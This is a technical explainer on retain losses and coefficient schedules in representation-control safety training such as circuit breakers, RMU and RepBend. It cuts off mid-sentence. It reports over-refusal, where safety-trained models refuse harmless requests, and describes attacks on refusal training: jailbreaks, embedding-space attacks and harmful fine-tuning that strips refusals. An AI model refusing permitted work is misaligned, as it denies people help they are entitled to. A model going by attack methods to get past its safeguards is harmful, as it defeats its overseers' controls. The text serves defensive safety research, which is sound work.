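# Retain losses and coefficient schedules in representation-control safety training

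## What a retain loss does and why this kind of training needs one

Developers usually make a large language model safe by training it on examples of refusals. Users get around this with jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request or trick the model into starting an answer. Refusal training has little effect once an answer has started. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Align in Depth* by supplying harmful answers one token at a time. The safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the second through eighth tokens of the harmful text about the same probability as the version without safety training did.

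Representation-control training fine-tunes a model with a loss on its internal activations, and not only on its output text. The aim is for harmful text to lead to internal states from which the model cannot continue usefully. Because the model uses the same internals for every harmless request, the training objective also needs a retain loss, which keeps the model's activations or outputs on benign text as they were. A coefficient schedule sets the weights of the safety loss and the retain loss at each training step.

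### Hidden states and losses on them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and a stack of layers updates that vector in turn, using information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation or a representation. After the last layer, a matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities of the next token.

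Training lowers a number called the loss by adjusting the model's weights along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Ordinary fine-tuning computes the loss from the next-token probabilities, the model's final output. A trainer can instead compute it from the hidden states, which are intermediate results of the same calculation. The trainer runs a passage through the model, measures how far the hidden states at a chosen layer are from some target, and sends the gradient back to the weights at and below that layer. The layers above get no gradient because the loss doesn't depend on them. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes such a set-up, in which the target layer and the set of trainable layers are separate settings.

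The target often comes from a frozen reference model, which is a copy of the model from before training. Running the same passage through both models shows how far training has moved the hidden states.

Many of these methods use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains an addition to it, called an adapter. The layer then computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Switching the adapter off gives back the frozen reference model, so training doesn't require a second copy in memory. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) chose LoRA because it made training more stable and preserved more of the model's ability than changing the weights directly.

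### The two-term objective

Most methods in this family fit one formula:

$$L = c_s\,L_{\text{safety}} + c_r\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

Training lowers the total loss L, which is the safety loss L_safety weighted by c_s plus the retain loss L_retain weighted by c_r. The trainer computes the safety loss on harmful text, and this loss falls as the model's hidden states on that text change in the desired way. The retain loss uses a separate body of benign text, the retain set, and grows as the model departs from its old behaviour on that text. In the most common version, it is the distance between the hidden states of the trained and the frozen model. The weight c_r is called the retain weight, and both weights can stay constant or follow a schedule. Each training step draws a batch of harmful text and a batch of benign text, computes both losses and makes one update using L.

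Two safety losses will serve as examples throughout. Write h(x) for the hidden state of the trained model on text x at the chosen layer, h₀(x) for that of the frozen model, and x_s for harmful text. Representation Rerouting (RR), the circuit-breaker method of Zou and colleagues, uses

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_s),\,h_0(x_s))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). At the start of training the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1. Training pushes it down to 0, where the loss becomes zero because the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Harmful text then produces hidden states orthogonal to the ones that used to lead to the harmful answer. When attacked, such a model commonly begins to comply and then produces meaningless text.

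Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who wanted to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from a model:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h(x_s) - c\,u \rVert_2^2$$

Here u is a random unit vector, drawn once and then fixed, and the scalar c sets the length of the target vector (it is not one of the two loss weights). The loss is an average over the tokens of the passage. The unlearning literature calls L_safety the forget loss and the harmful text the forget set, but their roles are the same. RMU fixes c_s at 1 and gives the retain loss a constant weight, α.

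Li and colleagues suggest that this works because very large activations in an early layer are hard for later layers to process. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024) derive the effect more formally in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They assume that training succeeds, so that every token of a hazardous passage has the hidden state c·u plus a small random error, and follow that state through the remaining layers with a first-order approximation. The next-token scores then have a normal distribution whose mean no longer depends on the prompt, so the model becomes less confident and produces wrong answers or nonsense. This result depends on the assumption that training succeeds, but it agrees with an experiment in which Li and colleagues attacked an RMU-trained model with an automated prompt search and still got gibberish after 2,500 optimisation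 steps.

### What the safety loss does on its own

Both safety losses are meant to make the model produce nonsense on hazardous text, but neither formula limits the effect to that text. If the chosen layer output c·u for every token of every input, the RMU loss would be exactly zero, but the model would be useless because the layers above would receive the same vector whatever the prompt. The RR loss would also be zero if training rotated every hidden state ninety degrees from its original direction, for recipes as well as for bomb-making. These solutions are easier to reach than one that disturbs only harmful text, because the weights would then have to separate harmful text from everything else, and that separation does not lower the safety loss.

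That follows from the algebra, but the amount of damage in practice depends on how much the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless text overlap. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) provides an extreme example from image classifiers. It compared the gradients from examples that a network should forget with those from examples it should keep. In networks that had not gone through grokking (a late jump in generalisation after very long training), the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.990 for a plain convolutional network and 0.999 for a ResNet, so an update aimed at one group affects the other almost equally. These figures should not be applied to language models, because photographs in one dataset probably have more in common than a weapons manual and a cookery book do.

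For language models, the best evidence is a controlled experiment by Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. "Entanglement" is their term for structure that two domains of knowledge share in a network. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the domain to forget. A technique called selective gradient masking steered what the models learned from biology articles into a small reserved set of weights. The researchers varied the share of training steps that used this technique from none to all, so the models differed in how much biology overlapped with other knowledge. They then ran three unlearning methods on all six models.

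At the same amount of forgetting, unlearning did about a quarter as much damage on retained text in the most disentangled models as in the most entangled one. This held for RMU and for a method based on gradient ascent. For the third method, which drives the weights away from their starting values, the damage was only 1.3 times lower and the error bars overlapped. The data and the unlearning algorithms were the same throughout, so shared structure looks like a cause of the damage and not just a correlate. However, the models are tiny, encyclopaedia articles on biology are not harmful text, and the masking may have changed more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues point out.

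All three methods already had a retain loss, so the experiment measured the damage that occurs despite one. The damage was greater on articles about medicine, chemistry and other fields close to biology, which no term protected. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes part of the damage to the safety losses, which in methods like RMU perturb hidden states without regard to the features in them, even though different kinds of knowledge occupy overlapping subspaces.

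A retain loss alone does not work either, because an unchanged model already satisfies it perfectly. *RA$^2$* (2026) shows this failure in an ablation. The method pulls the hidden states of forget text towards regions that retain text already occupies. Without this pull, the model preserved retained behaviour well but forgot almost nothing.

### From LoRRA to circuit breakers

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first method in this line, Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), which had no separate retain term. The paper applied LoRRA to honesty, power-seeking and immoral behaviour. It called a model honest if it asserts what it believes, and truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods.

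The honesty training took ordinary instructions from a public dataset. For each one, the frozen model processed the text twice, once with a request for a truthful answer added and once with a request for an untruthful one. The difference between the two sets of hidden states is the contrast vector, v. The target for the trained model was the frozen model's hidden state on the plain instruction, plus a multiple of v:

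$$L_{\text{LoRRA}} = \lVert h(x) - (h_0(x) + \alpha v) \rVert_2$$

The algorithm has one loss and one dataset, with no retain set or retain loss. The target still provides some protection, because the model has to reproduce its old hidden state plus an offset. When α is zero, the formula becomes the distance that later methods use as their retain loss. The training was also light. It used rank-8 adapters and ran for 40 to 80 steps, and the final checkpoint was chosen by its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 35.9% to 47.5%, and its average on standard question-answering tests also improved. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) later used LoRRA for honesty again, with a target of the same form, and found that the models lied less often but still lied sometimes.

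RMU instead uses a random vector as its target. This vector preserves nothing of the old hidden state, so any protection has to come from a second term on other text. Li and colleagues, who name representation engineering as their inspiration, added this term, the retain loss, to limit the decline in general ability. They computed both terms at a single layer and updated only that layer and the two below it. The protection was incomplete. The model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology, and it also lost its knowledge of basic computer security.

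The circuit-breaker work of 2024 took its adapters from LoRRA and its pairing of two datasets with two losses from RMU. It added the cosine loss and a schedule that moves weight from the safety term to the retain term. Zou and colleagues described the algorithm as LoRRA with a new loss. They applied the safety loss at layers 10 and 20, put adapters in every linear layer from 0 to 20, and trained for 150 steps, which took twenty minutes on one GPU. When they tried the RMU loss in the same set-up, it failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral-7B it made the model more resistant to attacks than the cosine loss did, but reduced its abilities more. They suggested, but did not test, that the method could target dishonesty with different training examples.

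Later work has kept the two-part form. Zhang and colleagues trained on the hidden states of the last layer with a retain loss and a "detoxify" loss, which steers harmful states towards those of a safe and relevant answer. RMU was still a main baseline in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

### What there is to protect

The usual measure of success for the safety term is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, often disguised, with which the model complies. Zou and colleagues took their requests and most of their attacks from HarmBench, a standard collection, and had a classifier judge the answers. Gibberish does not count as compliance, so a model wrecked by training would have an ASR of zero. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) make the same point about unlearning in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping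 Works for Unlearning*: a model that can never answer reveals nothing harmful but has no practical use.

So a low ASR means little until someone has checked what the model can still do. The most familiar check measures benchmark ability, which is accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

A model can stay accurate but still refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. According to Zhang and colleagues, training a model to catch more malicious prompts tends to make it catch more legitimate ones that resemble them. Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal by giving models 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with ChatGPT, and searching the answers for stock refusal phrases. For models with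 circuit breakers, they also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, which can detect nonsensical answers that contain no refusal phrase. Llama-3's over-refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% with circuit breakers.

The retain loss should also protect fluency, the ability to write coherent text that follows the instruction through a whole answer and over several turns. Multiple-choice tests can miss a drop in fluency because their scoring often depends only on which of four letters gets the highest score from the model. When Li and colleagues applied SCRUB, an older unlearning method, to the model Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 58.1% to 51.2%, while the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.43.

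## Anchoring hidden states to the frozen model

The usual retain loss, the Euclidean distance between trained and frozen hidden states, is called the L2 anchor. To compute it, the trainer draws a batch from the retain set and runs it through both models, tracking gradients only in the trained one. Every token then has two hidden states at each layer, h from the trained model and h₀ from the frozen one. Their difference, d = h − h₀, is the drift. The trainer takes the length of the drift for each token at the chosen layers and averages:

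$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{|S|\sum_t m_t}\sum_{\ell\in S}\sum_t m_t\,\big\lVert h_t^{(\ell)} - h_{0,t}^{(\ell)}\big\rVert_2$$

S is the set of anchored layers. The mask m_t is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding, the filler added to make all texts in a batch the same length. Without the mask, the loss would also anchor the hidden states of padding, which serves no purpose. The divisor should count only real tokens. If it counts every position, a batch that is half padding gives half the loss it should, so the effective retain weight varies with the length of the texts.

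The effect of a given retain weight also depends on how the loss is averaged. The retain loss in the algorithm of Zou and colleagues is a norm of the difference between two batches of hidden states, but the notation doesn't specify whether to take one norm per token or one over the whole batch. Suppose a batch has 10,000 tokens whose states have all drifted equally far. The gradient on each token's state has length 1/10,000 if the per-token norms are averaged and 1/100 if a single norm is taken over the batch, so the same retain weight constrains the states 100 times as strongly with the single norm.

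### Three losses under one name

Authors use "L2" for at least three losses: the norm of the drift, the squared norm, and the mean squared error, which is the squared norm divided by the number of dimensions n. The frozen state h₀ is a constant, so the gradient with respect to h is the gradient with respect to d. For the norm, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_i}\Big(\sum_j d_j^2\Big)^{1/2} = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

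The gradient of the unsquared norm is a vector of length 1 along the drift d. The squared norm has gradient 2d, and the mean squared error has gradient 2d/n, where n is the number of dimensions. Training steps against the gradient, so all three losses pull the hidden state straight back towards its old value, but with very different strengths. The table gives the numbers for a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions.

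| Loss | Gradient | Loss at drift 5 | Gradient length at drift 5 | Gradient length at drift 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, ‖d‖ | d/‖d‖ | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared norm, ‖d‖² | 2d | 25 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Mean squared error, ‖d‖²/n | 2d/n | 0.0061 | 0.0024 | 0.000024 |

The gradient of the norm has the same magnitude at a drift of 0.05 as at a drift of 5, because dividing by ‖d‖ leaves only the drift's direction. The gradients of the other two losses shrink in proportion to the drift.

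To see how this affects the balance with the safety loss, suppose a benign hidden state can move freely and the safety loss pushes it with a constant force g, while the anchor has retain weight c_r. Under the norm, the state doesn't move if g is smaller than c_r, and the anchor never stops it if g is larger. Under the squared norm, the state comes to rest at a drift of g/(2c_r), and under the mean squared error at n·g/(2c_r). With g = 0.01 and c_r = 1, the resting drifts are 0, 0.005 and about 20 respectively. In real training, both losses act through shared weights, so hidden states can't move independently, and finite steps make the state jitter around zero drift under the norm instead of settling there, but the difference in scale remains. Optimisers such as Adam compensate for rescaling the whole loss, but not for rescaling only one of its two terms.

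Imprecise descriptions of an anchoring penalty can lead readers to implement the wrong one. Zou and colleagues wrote the circuit-breaker anchor as a plain norm, but *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it as a squared norm. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) called its penalty a mean squared error and gave it a weight of 50, although its formula is a squared norm that is not divided by the number of dimensions, n. On a model with 4,096 dimensions, a reader who uses a library function for mean squared error gets a penalty 4,096 times weaker than the formula's and would need a weight of about 205,000 to match it.

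Before the first update, the two models are identical, so d = 0. The squared forms have a gradient of zero at that point, so they don't affect the first step. The norm's gradient is undefined because d/‖d‖ becomes 0/0. PyTorch's built-in norm gives a gradient of zero in this case, but a hand-written square root of a sum of squares gives NaN, which corrupts the weights in the first step.

The safety loss alone therefore determines the direction of the first update. The RMU loss has a large gradient at that point, but the RR loss has zero gradient in exact arithmetic because its cosine is at its maximum of 1. Rounding error presumably starts the movement. From the second step on, the gradient of a norm anchor is at full strength, while the gradients of the squared forms grow only as the hidden states drift.

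### Which layers to anchor

An anchor doesn't directly restrain trained weights above its own layer. If every benign token's hidden state at layer 20 of a circuit-breaker model stays the same, the frozen layers above receive the same input as before and the output can't change. One anchor at the top of the trained layers is therefore enough in principle, provided that the drift there goes to zero. Anchors at lower layers are then redundant, though in practice they may help by giving the lower weights a more direct signal. The released code is the safest guide to which layers Zou and colleagues anchored.

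When every layer has adapters, the anchor has to extend to the final layer. Lu and colleagues tested this in a different setting, harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer fine-tunes a safe model on data that contain harmful examples. As a defence, the provider adds an L2 penalty that holds the final hidden state of a few harmful prompts at the value that leads to a refusal. The mechanism is the same as with a retain set, except that the anchored text is harmful instead of harmless. They measured the harmful score, which is the percentage of answers to 1,000 unseen malicious questions that a moderation model judged harmful.

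Lu and colleagues trained adapters in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and varied which layer they anchored. The harmful score was 67.8 without an anchor, 76.8 with the anchor at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30 and 5.8 at layer 32. Leaving two layers free above the anchor at layer 30 was enough to bring back most of the harmful behaviour. Layer numbering is therefore worth checking, since some libraries count the embeddings as entry 0, which can easily put the anchor one layer too low.

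Other methods anchor a range of layers. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepBend, which pushes hidden states on harmful text away from their old values with no fixed end point. Its retain term is half the plain norm, over layers and token positions that the user chooses. RepBend worked best at layer 20 and above, and Simko and colleagues took their harmful states from layers 20 to 31 for the same reason. Both groups had adapters throughout the network, so a range that includes the last layer makes sense.

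An anchor can also cover all layers, in which case the form of the loss determines how strongly it pulls on each one. Hidden-state norms tend to grow with depth, so the same relative drift is larger in absolute terms in later layers. A squared norm therefore pulls hardest on those layers, whereas an unsquared norm pulls on every layer equally.

### The triplet loss

The L2 anchor compares a benign state only with its old value. Simko and colleagues added a comparison with harmful states. They started from the triplet loss, which came out of face recognition and requires an example to be closer to a similar example than to a dissimilar one by at least a set margin. Write h̄_s for the mean of the trained model's hidden states on the harmful texts in the batch, D for a distance and m for the margin. The benign half of their loss is then

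$$L_{\text{benign}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(D(h, h_0) - D(h, \bar h_s) + m\big)$$

where h and h₀ are the new and old states on a benign text. (One equation in the paper has a harmful state in the second distance, but the algorithm and the surrounding text use the benign one.) The first distance is the ordinary anchor. The second rewards benign states for being far from harmful ones. A matching harmful half pulls harmful states towards their common mean and away from their old values, and a third term compares the output distributions of the two models. D was an even mix of Euclidean and cosine distance. Because cosine distance never exceeds 2 and the benign margin was 500, the Euclidean part must have done nearly all the work.

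This loss doesn't hold benign states in place as strictly as an anchor does. For Euclidean distance, D(h, h₀) − D(h, h̄_s) is at least −D(h₀, h̄_s) by the triangle inequality. It reaches this minimum at h₀ and at every point on the line that starts at h₀ and runs directly away from the harmful mean, so a benign state can drift along this line without increasing the loss. The loss can reach zero only when the harmful mean is at least m away from h₀, so this retain loss is partly a second safety loss that drives harmful states away. With squared distances, the difference would have no minimum, because the quadratic terms cancel and leave a constant gradient until the ReLU switches off.

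Simko and colleagues argue that the earlier losses are special cases of theirs. Their proof replaces some of the distances in their loss with a "null distance" that is always zero. Replacing the second distance in the benign half leaves only the anchor. Replacing the pull towards the mean in the harmful half, and using 1 − cos with a margin of 1 for the other distance there, reduces that half to ReLU(cos), which is the RR loss. For RepBend, they leave out its output-distribution term and make the harmful margin so large that the ReLU has no effect.

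They also replace RepBend's average similarity between pairs of harmful states with the similarity of each state to the mean. This keeps the best solution the same but changes the gradients during training, so the second reduction is less exact than the first.

The algebra shows that the triplet loss is more general, but not that its extra benign term is useful. An ablation on Llama-3-8B removed only that term. Accuracy on MMLU was 63.84% without it and 63.85% with it, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 73.8% without it and 74.3% with it. Attacks that optimise the input embeddings directly succeeded on three of 41 harmful behaviours (7.3%) without the term and five (12.2%) with it, according to one judge's scores. A second judge's scores reversed that ranking. The full loss did slightly better against text attacks. Simko and colleagues conclude that the term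 is important, but these results give little support for that, and none for the claim that it improves retention.

RepBend's results also suggest that an explicit separation term may be unnecessary. RepBend has no such term, yet when Yousefpour and colleagues compared activations on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the two groups were farther apart after training than before, especially in the later layers.

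There is better evidence for the margin on the harmful side. RepBend pushes harmful states away with a negative norm, whose force never fades, like the pull of a norm anchor. Simko and colleagues found that the public RepBend version of Llama-3-8B scored 49.1% on GSM8K, against 75.4% for the original model. Their RepBend-like variant, with a margin to stop the push, scored 73.8%. The two models also differed in their distances and loss weights, so the margin may not explain the whole gap. Still, when an anchor looks too weak, the cause may be a safety loss with no margin to stop its push.

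### Drift and behaviour

The L2 anchor relies on the assumption that a model whose hidden states have barely changed will behave as it did before. This is true if there is no drift, but training usually leaves some.

Lu and colleagues tested the assumption by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for 600 steps on 500 harmful examples, with an L2 penalty that tied the hidden states at all layers to those of the safe model. Between steps 120 and 480, the average drift stayed near 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. They also trained the same model without a penalty on 500 examples from SST-2, a harmless task of classifying the sentiment of film reviews. This moved the hidden states further than the harmful fine-tuning that removed most of the refusals.

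The same thing happened with distances between weights. In a parallel run with a penalty on the weights, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73 while the distance from the original weights fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88.

This is possible because the score of a token is the dot product of the final hidden state with that token's vector w, so a drift d in the hidden state changes the score by d·w. For a fixed length of d, that change can be anything from −‖d‖‖w‖ to +‖d‖‖w‖, depending on the angle between d and w. A penalty on length restricts the hidden state to a ball around its old value, but states within a ball of radius 35 in thousands of dimensions can produce many different behaviours. Averaging the penalty can also hide important changes, because whether a model refuses or complies often depends on the first few tokens of the answer, and a large shift there barely moves a mean over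 all tokens and layers.

The result carries over to retention only in part. In the stress test, the training loss directly rewarded harmful answers, so training kept pushing the model towards them in whatever ways the penalty was too small to prevent. In representation-control training, the safety loss is computed on text outside the retain set. Making benign answers worse does not lower this loss, so any damage to them is a side effect. Performance on an anchored retain set should therefore fall less than the stress test suggests for the same amount of drift. The exception is benign text that closely resembles harmful text, where the safety and retain losses conflict.

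The experiment also does not show that L2 anchors fail in general. The penalty was weak enough to let the drift reach 35, and the same researchers got a harmful score of 5.8 with a stronger L2 penalty at the last layer. The general lesson for monitoring is that a flat retain loss curve does not prove that behaviour has stopped changing.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained models to refuse harmful requests and measured how far the hidden state of the last prompt token moved at each layer, using 400 benign and jailbreak instructions. None of its methods used a loss on hidden states or an anchor. Compared with training all the weights, LoRA moved the hidden states less on benign prompts and more on jailbreak prompts, as a retain loss is meant to do. LoRA also changed the weights more in most layers, so the size of a weight update is a poor guide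 to how far hidden states drift.

In experiments by Mou and colleagues, models whose hidden states drifted less on benign prompts also lost less ability. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on refusals alone lowered its MMLU accuracy from 54.5% to 9.3% with full fine-tuning, but only to 53.5% with LoRA.

Their results for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, fit less well. DPO generally moved hidden states less than refusal training did. But full DPO training on safety data alone still cut the same model's MMLU accuracy to 11.8%, while its score on a mathematics test stayed at 45.8%. If DPO also moved this model's hidden states less on average, the smaller shift led to almost the same collapse on MMLU as refusal training and no loss on the mathematics test. Manual inspection showed that models trained only on safety data, by either method, often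 refused benign instructions.

### Anchoring only some directions

If the direction of drift matters more than its length, a penalty can target particular directions and leave the others free. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, did this to preserve refusals while a safe model learns a new task. They first extract from the safe model a small set of directions in the hidden states that control refusal. With these directions as the orthonormal columns of a matrix B, the product P = BBᵀ projects any vector onto the subspace that they span. The original weights stay frozen, and small trained modules edit the hidden states at certain layers and token positions. The penalty is

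$$L_{\text{geom}} = \lVert P(\tilde h - h)\rVert_2^2$$

where h and h̃ are the states before and after an edit. Its gradient, 2P(h̃ − h), lies entirely inside the refusal subspace. Take an edit of length 5 with a component of length 3 inside the subspace and 4 outside it. A full squared anchor would charge 25 for it. This penalty charges 9, and the part outside costs nothing however large it becomes.

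Asif and Mohammadi Amiri motivate the design with an experiment in which they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and tracked the part of the hidden state in the refusal subspace. That part shrank steadily, closely matching the rise in attack success rate. In the stress test by Lu and colleagues, by contrast, total drift stayed flat while refusals disappeared. The two experiments used different training data and penalties, so they aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that movement along a few relevant directions can be a better indicator of lost refusals than total distance.

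The restriction has a weakness that a full anchor at the top layer doesn't have. It penalizes only what each module adds at its own layer. An edit outside the refusal subspace at one layer passes through the nonlinear layers above and can change the hidden state within a later layer's refusal subspace, where no term penalizes that change. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri cite earlier findings that orthogonal directions aren't necessarily independent in their effects.

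RefusalGuard also differs from a retain loss in that it protects refusal rather than benign ability. Refusal seems to occupy a few directions that researchers can find by comparing prompts. Benign ability includes grammar, arithmetic, factual knowledge and much else, and it probably has no comparably small subspace. A restricted anchor for retention would more plausibly penalise drift in every direction except the few that the safety loss needs. That would leave benign prompts unprotected in those few directions, so it could allow the over-refusal that a retain loss should prevent.

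## Holding the output distribution in place with KL and cross-entropy terms

A retain loss can also act on the model's predictions instead of its hidden states. Everything a user sees is generated from the next-token probabilities, so keeping them the same on benign text protects behaviour directly. The cross-entropy term does this by training the model to predict reference answers to benign prompts. The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term penalises differences between the trained model's probabilities and the frozen model's. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) lists both as widely used retain losses for unlearning.

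### Definitions and a three-token example

Take a benign prompt with a reference answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T. Write p_t(v) for the probability that the trained model gives token v at position t, after the prompt and the earlier answer tokens, and p₀,t(v) for the frozen model's probability. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_v p_{0,t}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{0,t}(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

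The cross-entropy term depends only on the probability of the reference token, while the KL term depends on the whole distribution.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "Sure", "Here" and "Sorry", and the frozen model begins its answer to a harmless request with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The reference answer begins with "Sure". The table gives the losses at this one position, using natural logarithms, for an unchanged model and for two possible results of training. The last column gives the KL divergence with the frozen and trained models swapped.

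| Trained model: Sure, Here, Sorry | Cross-entropy | KL, frozen model first | KL, trained model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 (unchanged) | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.989, 0.001, 0.01 ("Here" lost) | 0.01 | 2.03 | 0.49 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 (more refusals) | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

Suppose the reference answer starts with "Sure", but "Here" would also be a good start. Cross-entropy at that position depends only on the probability of "Sure". If training moves all the probability of "Here" to "Sure", cross-entropy falls even though the model has lost a good way to start its answer. If the probability moves from "Here" to refusals instead, the model can refuse twenty times as often with no change in cross-entropy. The KL term penalises both changes. In a real answer, later tokens would make cross-entropy more informative, but at each position it still doesn't depend on how the model divides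 the remaining probability among other tokens.

The gradient of the cross-entropy term with respect to the token scores is p − e, where e is 1 for the reference token and 0 for the others. The gradient of the KL term is p − p₀. For the unchanged model, the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.40, 0.39, 0.01) and the KL gradient is zero. The cross-entropy term therefore changes the model from the first step, even with no safety loss, while the KL term, like a squared L2 anchor, has no effect until something else has moved the model.

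If the reference tokens are random samples from the frozen model, e averages to p₀, so the two gradients match on average. Cross-entropy training on these samples is therefore a noisy version of the KL term, and it doesn't need the frozen model during training. This only works for answers sampled from the unmodified probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so training on greedy answers pushes the model towards the second row of the table.

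### The two directions of KL

Forward KL is the divergence with the frozen model first, and reverse KL has the trained model first. Forward KL is large when the trained model gives a low probability to something the frozen model would often write, such as "Here" in the second row. Reverse KL is large when the trained model often writes something the frozen model would almost never write, such as the refusals in the third row. For small changes, both are close to half the sum of (p − p₀)²/p₀ over the vocabulary, so the direction matters mainly when the two models' output distributions differ a lot.

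*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) uses forward KL, which it describes as the standard choice, because it penalises low probabilities where the original model was confident. But the retain losses in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* and *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) put the trained model first, which makes them reverse KL. In theory, reverse KL looks better suited to preventing over-refusal, since new refusals are behaviour that the frozen model didn't show. The order of arguments in code can also differ from the usual notation. PyTorch's `kl_div` computes forward KL, but takes the trained model's log-probabilities first and the frozen model's probabilities second.

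KL has no upper limit, so one token whose probability has collapsed can dominate a batch's loss. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) instead uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because the gradient of forward KL on each token score is p − p₀, which always lies between −1 and 1. The paper proves that the Jensen-Shannon gradient is even smaller, so switching to it partly acts like lowering the retain weight.

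### Tokens, memory and time

Trainers normally compute the cross-entropy term on answer tokens only, because the model doesn't need to learn to write the user's prompt. The KL term needs no reference answer, so it can cover every token of any text. *Unlearning What Matters* sums it over every token of a passage after the first, while the mean-teacher paper averages over tokens. For a 500-token passage, the sum is about 500 times the average, so a retain weight from one paper can be badly wrong in the other's code.

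The KL term needs the frozen model's probabilities for every batch. With LoRA, this takes only an extra forward pass with the adapter switched off, but training all the weights requires a second copy of the model. A 70-billion-parameter model and its frozen copy together take about 280 GB, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026).

The probabilities also take up memory. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one set of scores for a batch of 16,384 tokens takes 8.4 GB at four bytes per number, and the KL term needs a set from each model. Hidden states with 4,096 dimensions take 0.27 GB for the same batch. A trainer can reduce peak memory use by processing the batch in slices.

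A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the frozen model's forward pass adds about a third to the compute for a retain batch. Output-level terms also require both passes to run through the whole network, whereas the passes for an anchor at layer 20 can stop there. Shkabrii and colleagues timed several unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B with a collection of news articles. An epoch of RMU, which works at an intermediate layer, took 148 seconds, while an epoch of gradient difference, which raises the cross-entropy on forget text and lowers it on retain text, took 247 seconds.

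### What each term protects and misses

Cross-entropy training teaches the model to imitate the reference answers. If those answers are worse than what the model would have written, the retain loss lowers the model's quality. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) gives this as a likely reason to prefer KL. Its method perturbs hidden states to provoke harmful behaviour and trains the model to resist. The experiments used a cross-entropy term for Llama-2 and a KL term for Llama-3, because KL better preserved the abilities of more capable models.

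A baseline run by Yousefpour and colleagues shows how far cross-entropy alone can move a model. They fine-tuned two chat models for one epoch on their safe texts, with no loss on harmful answers. The MT-Bench score, out of ten, fell from 7.72 to 5.98 for Mistral-7B and from 7.84 to 6.88 for Llama-3-8B. Mistral's attack success rate on HarmBench also fell, from 50.9% to 4.7%, so the safe texts evidently included refusals of harmful requests. Training on ordinary benign answers may therefore not explain the whole drop in MT-Bench scores.

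Cross-entropy can also make retention look better than it is. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, Shkabrii and colleagues found that two unlearning methods produced models with higher utility scores than the original. Both methods trained on retain answers that were also in the utility test.

A KL term trains the model to match the frozen model's output distribution, including its faults. Llama-3-8B complied with 92.0% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection that includes benign requests worded like jailbreaks. A perfect KL match on those prompts would preserve the refusals on the other 8%. Cross-entropy training on good answers could reduce those refusals.

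KL also treats hidden-state drift differently from an L2 anchor. A drift d in the final hidden state changes the score of token v by d·w_v, where w_v is the token's output vector, so for small drifts

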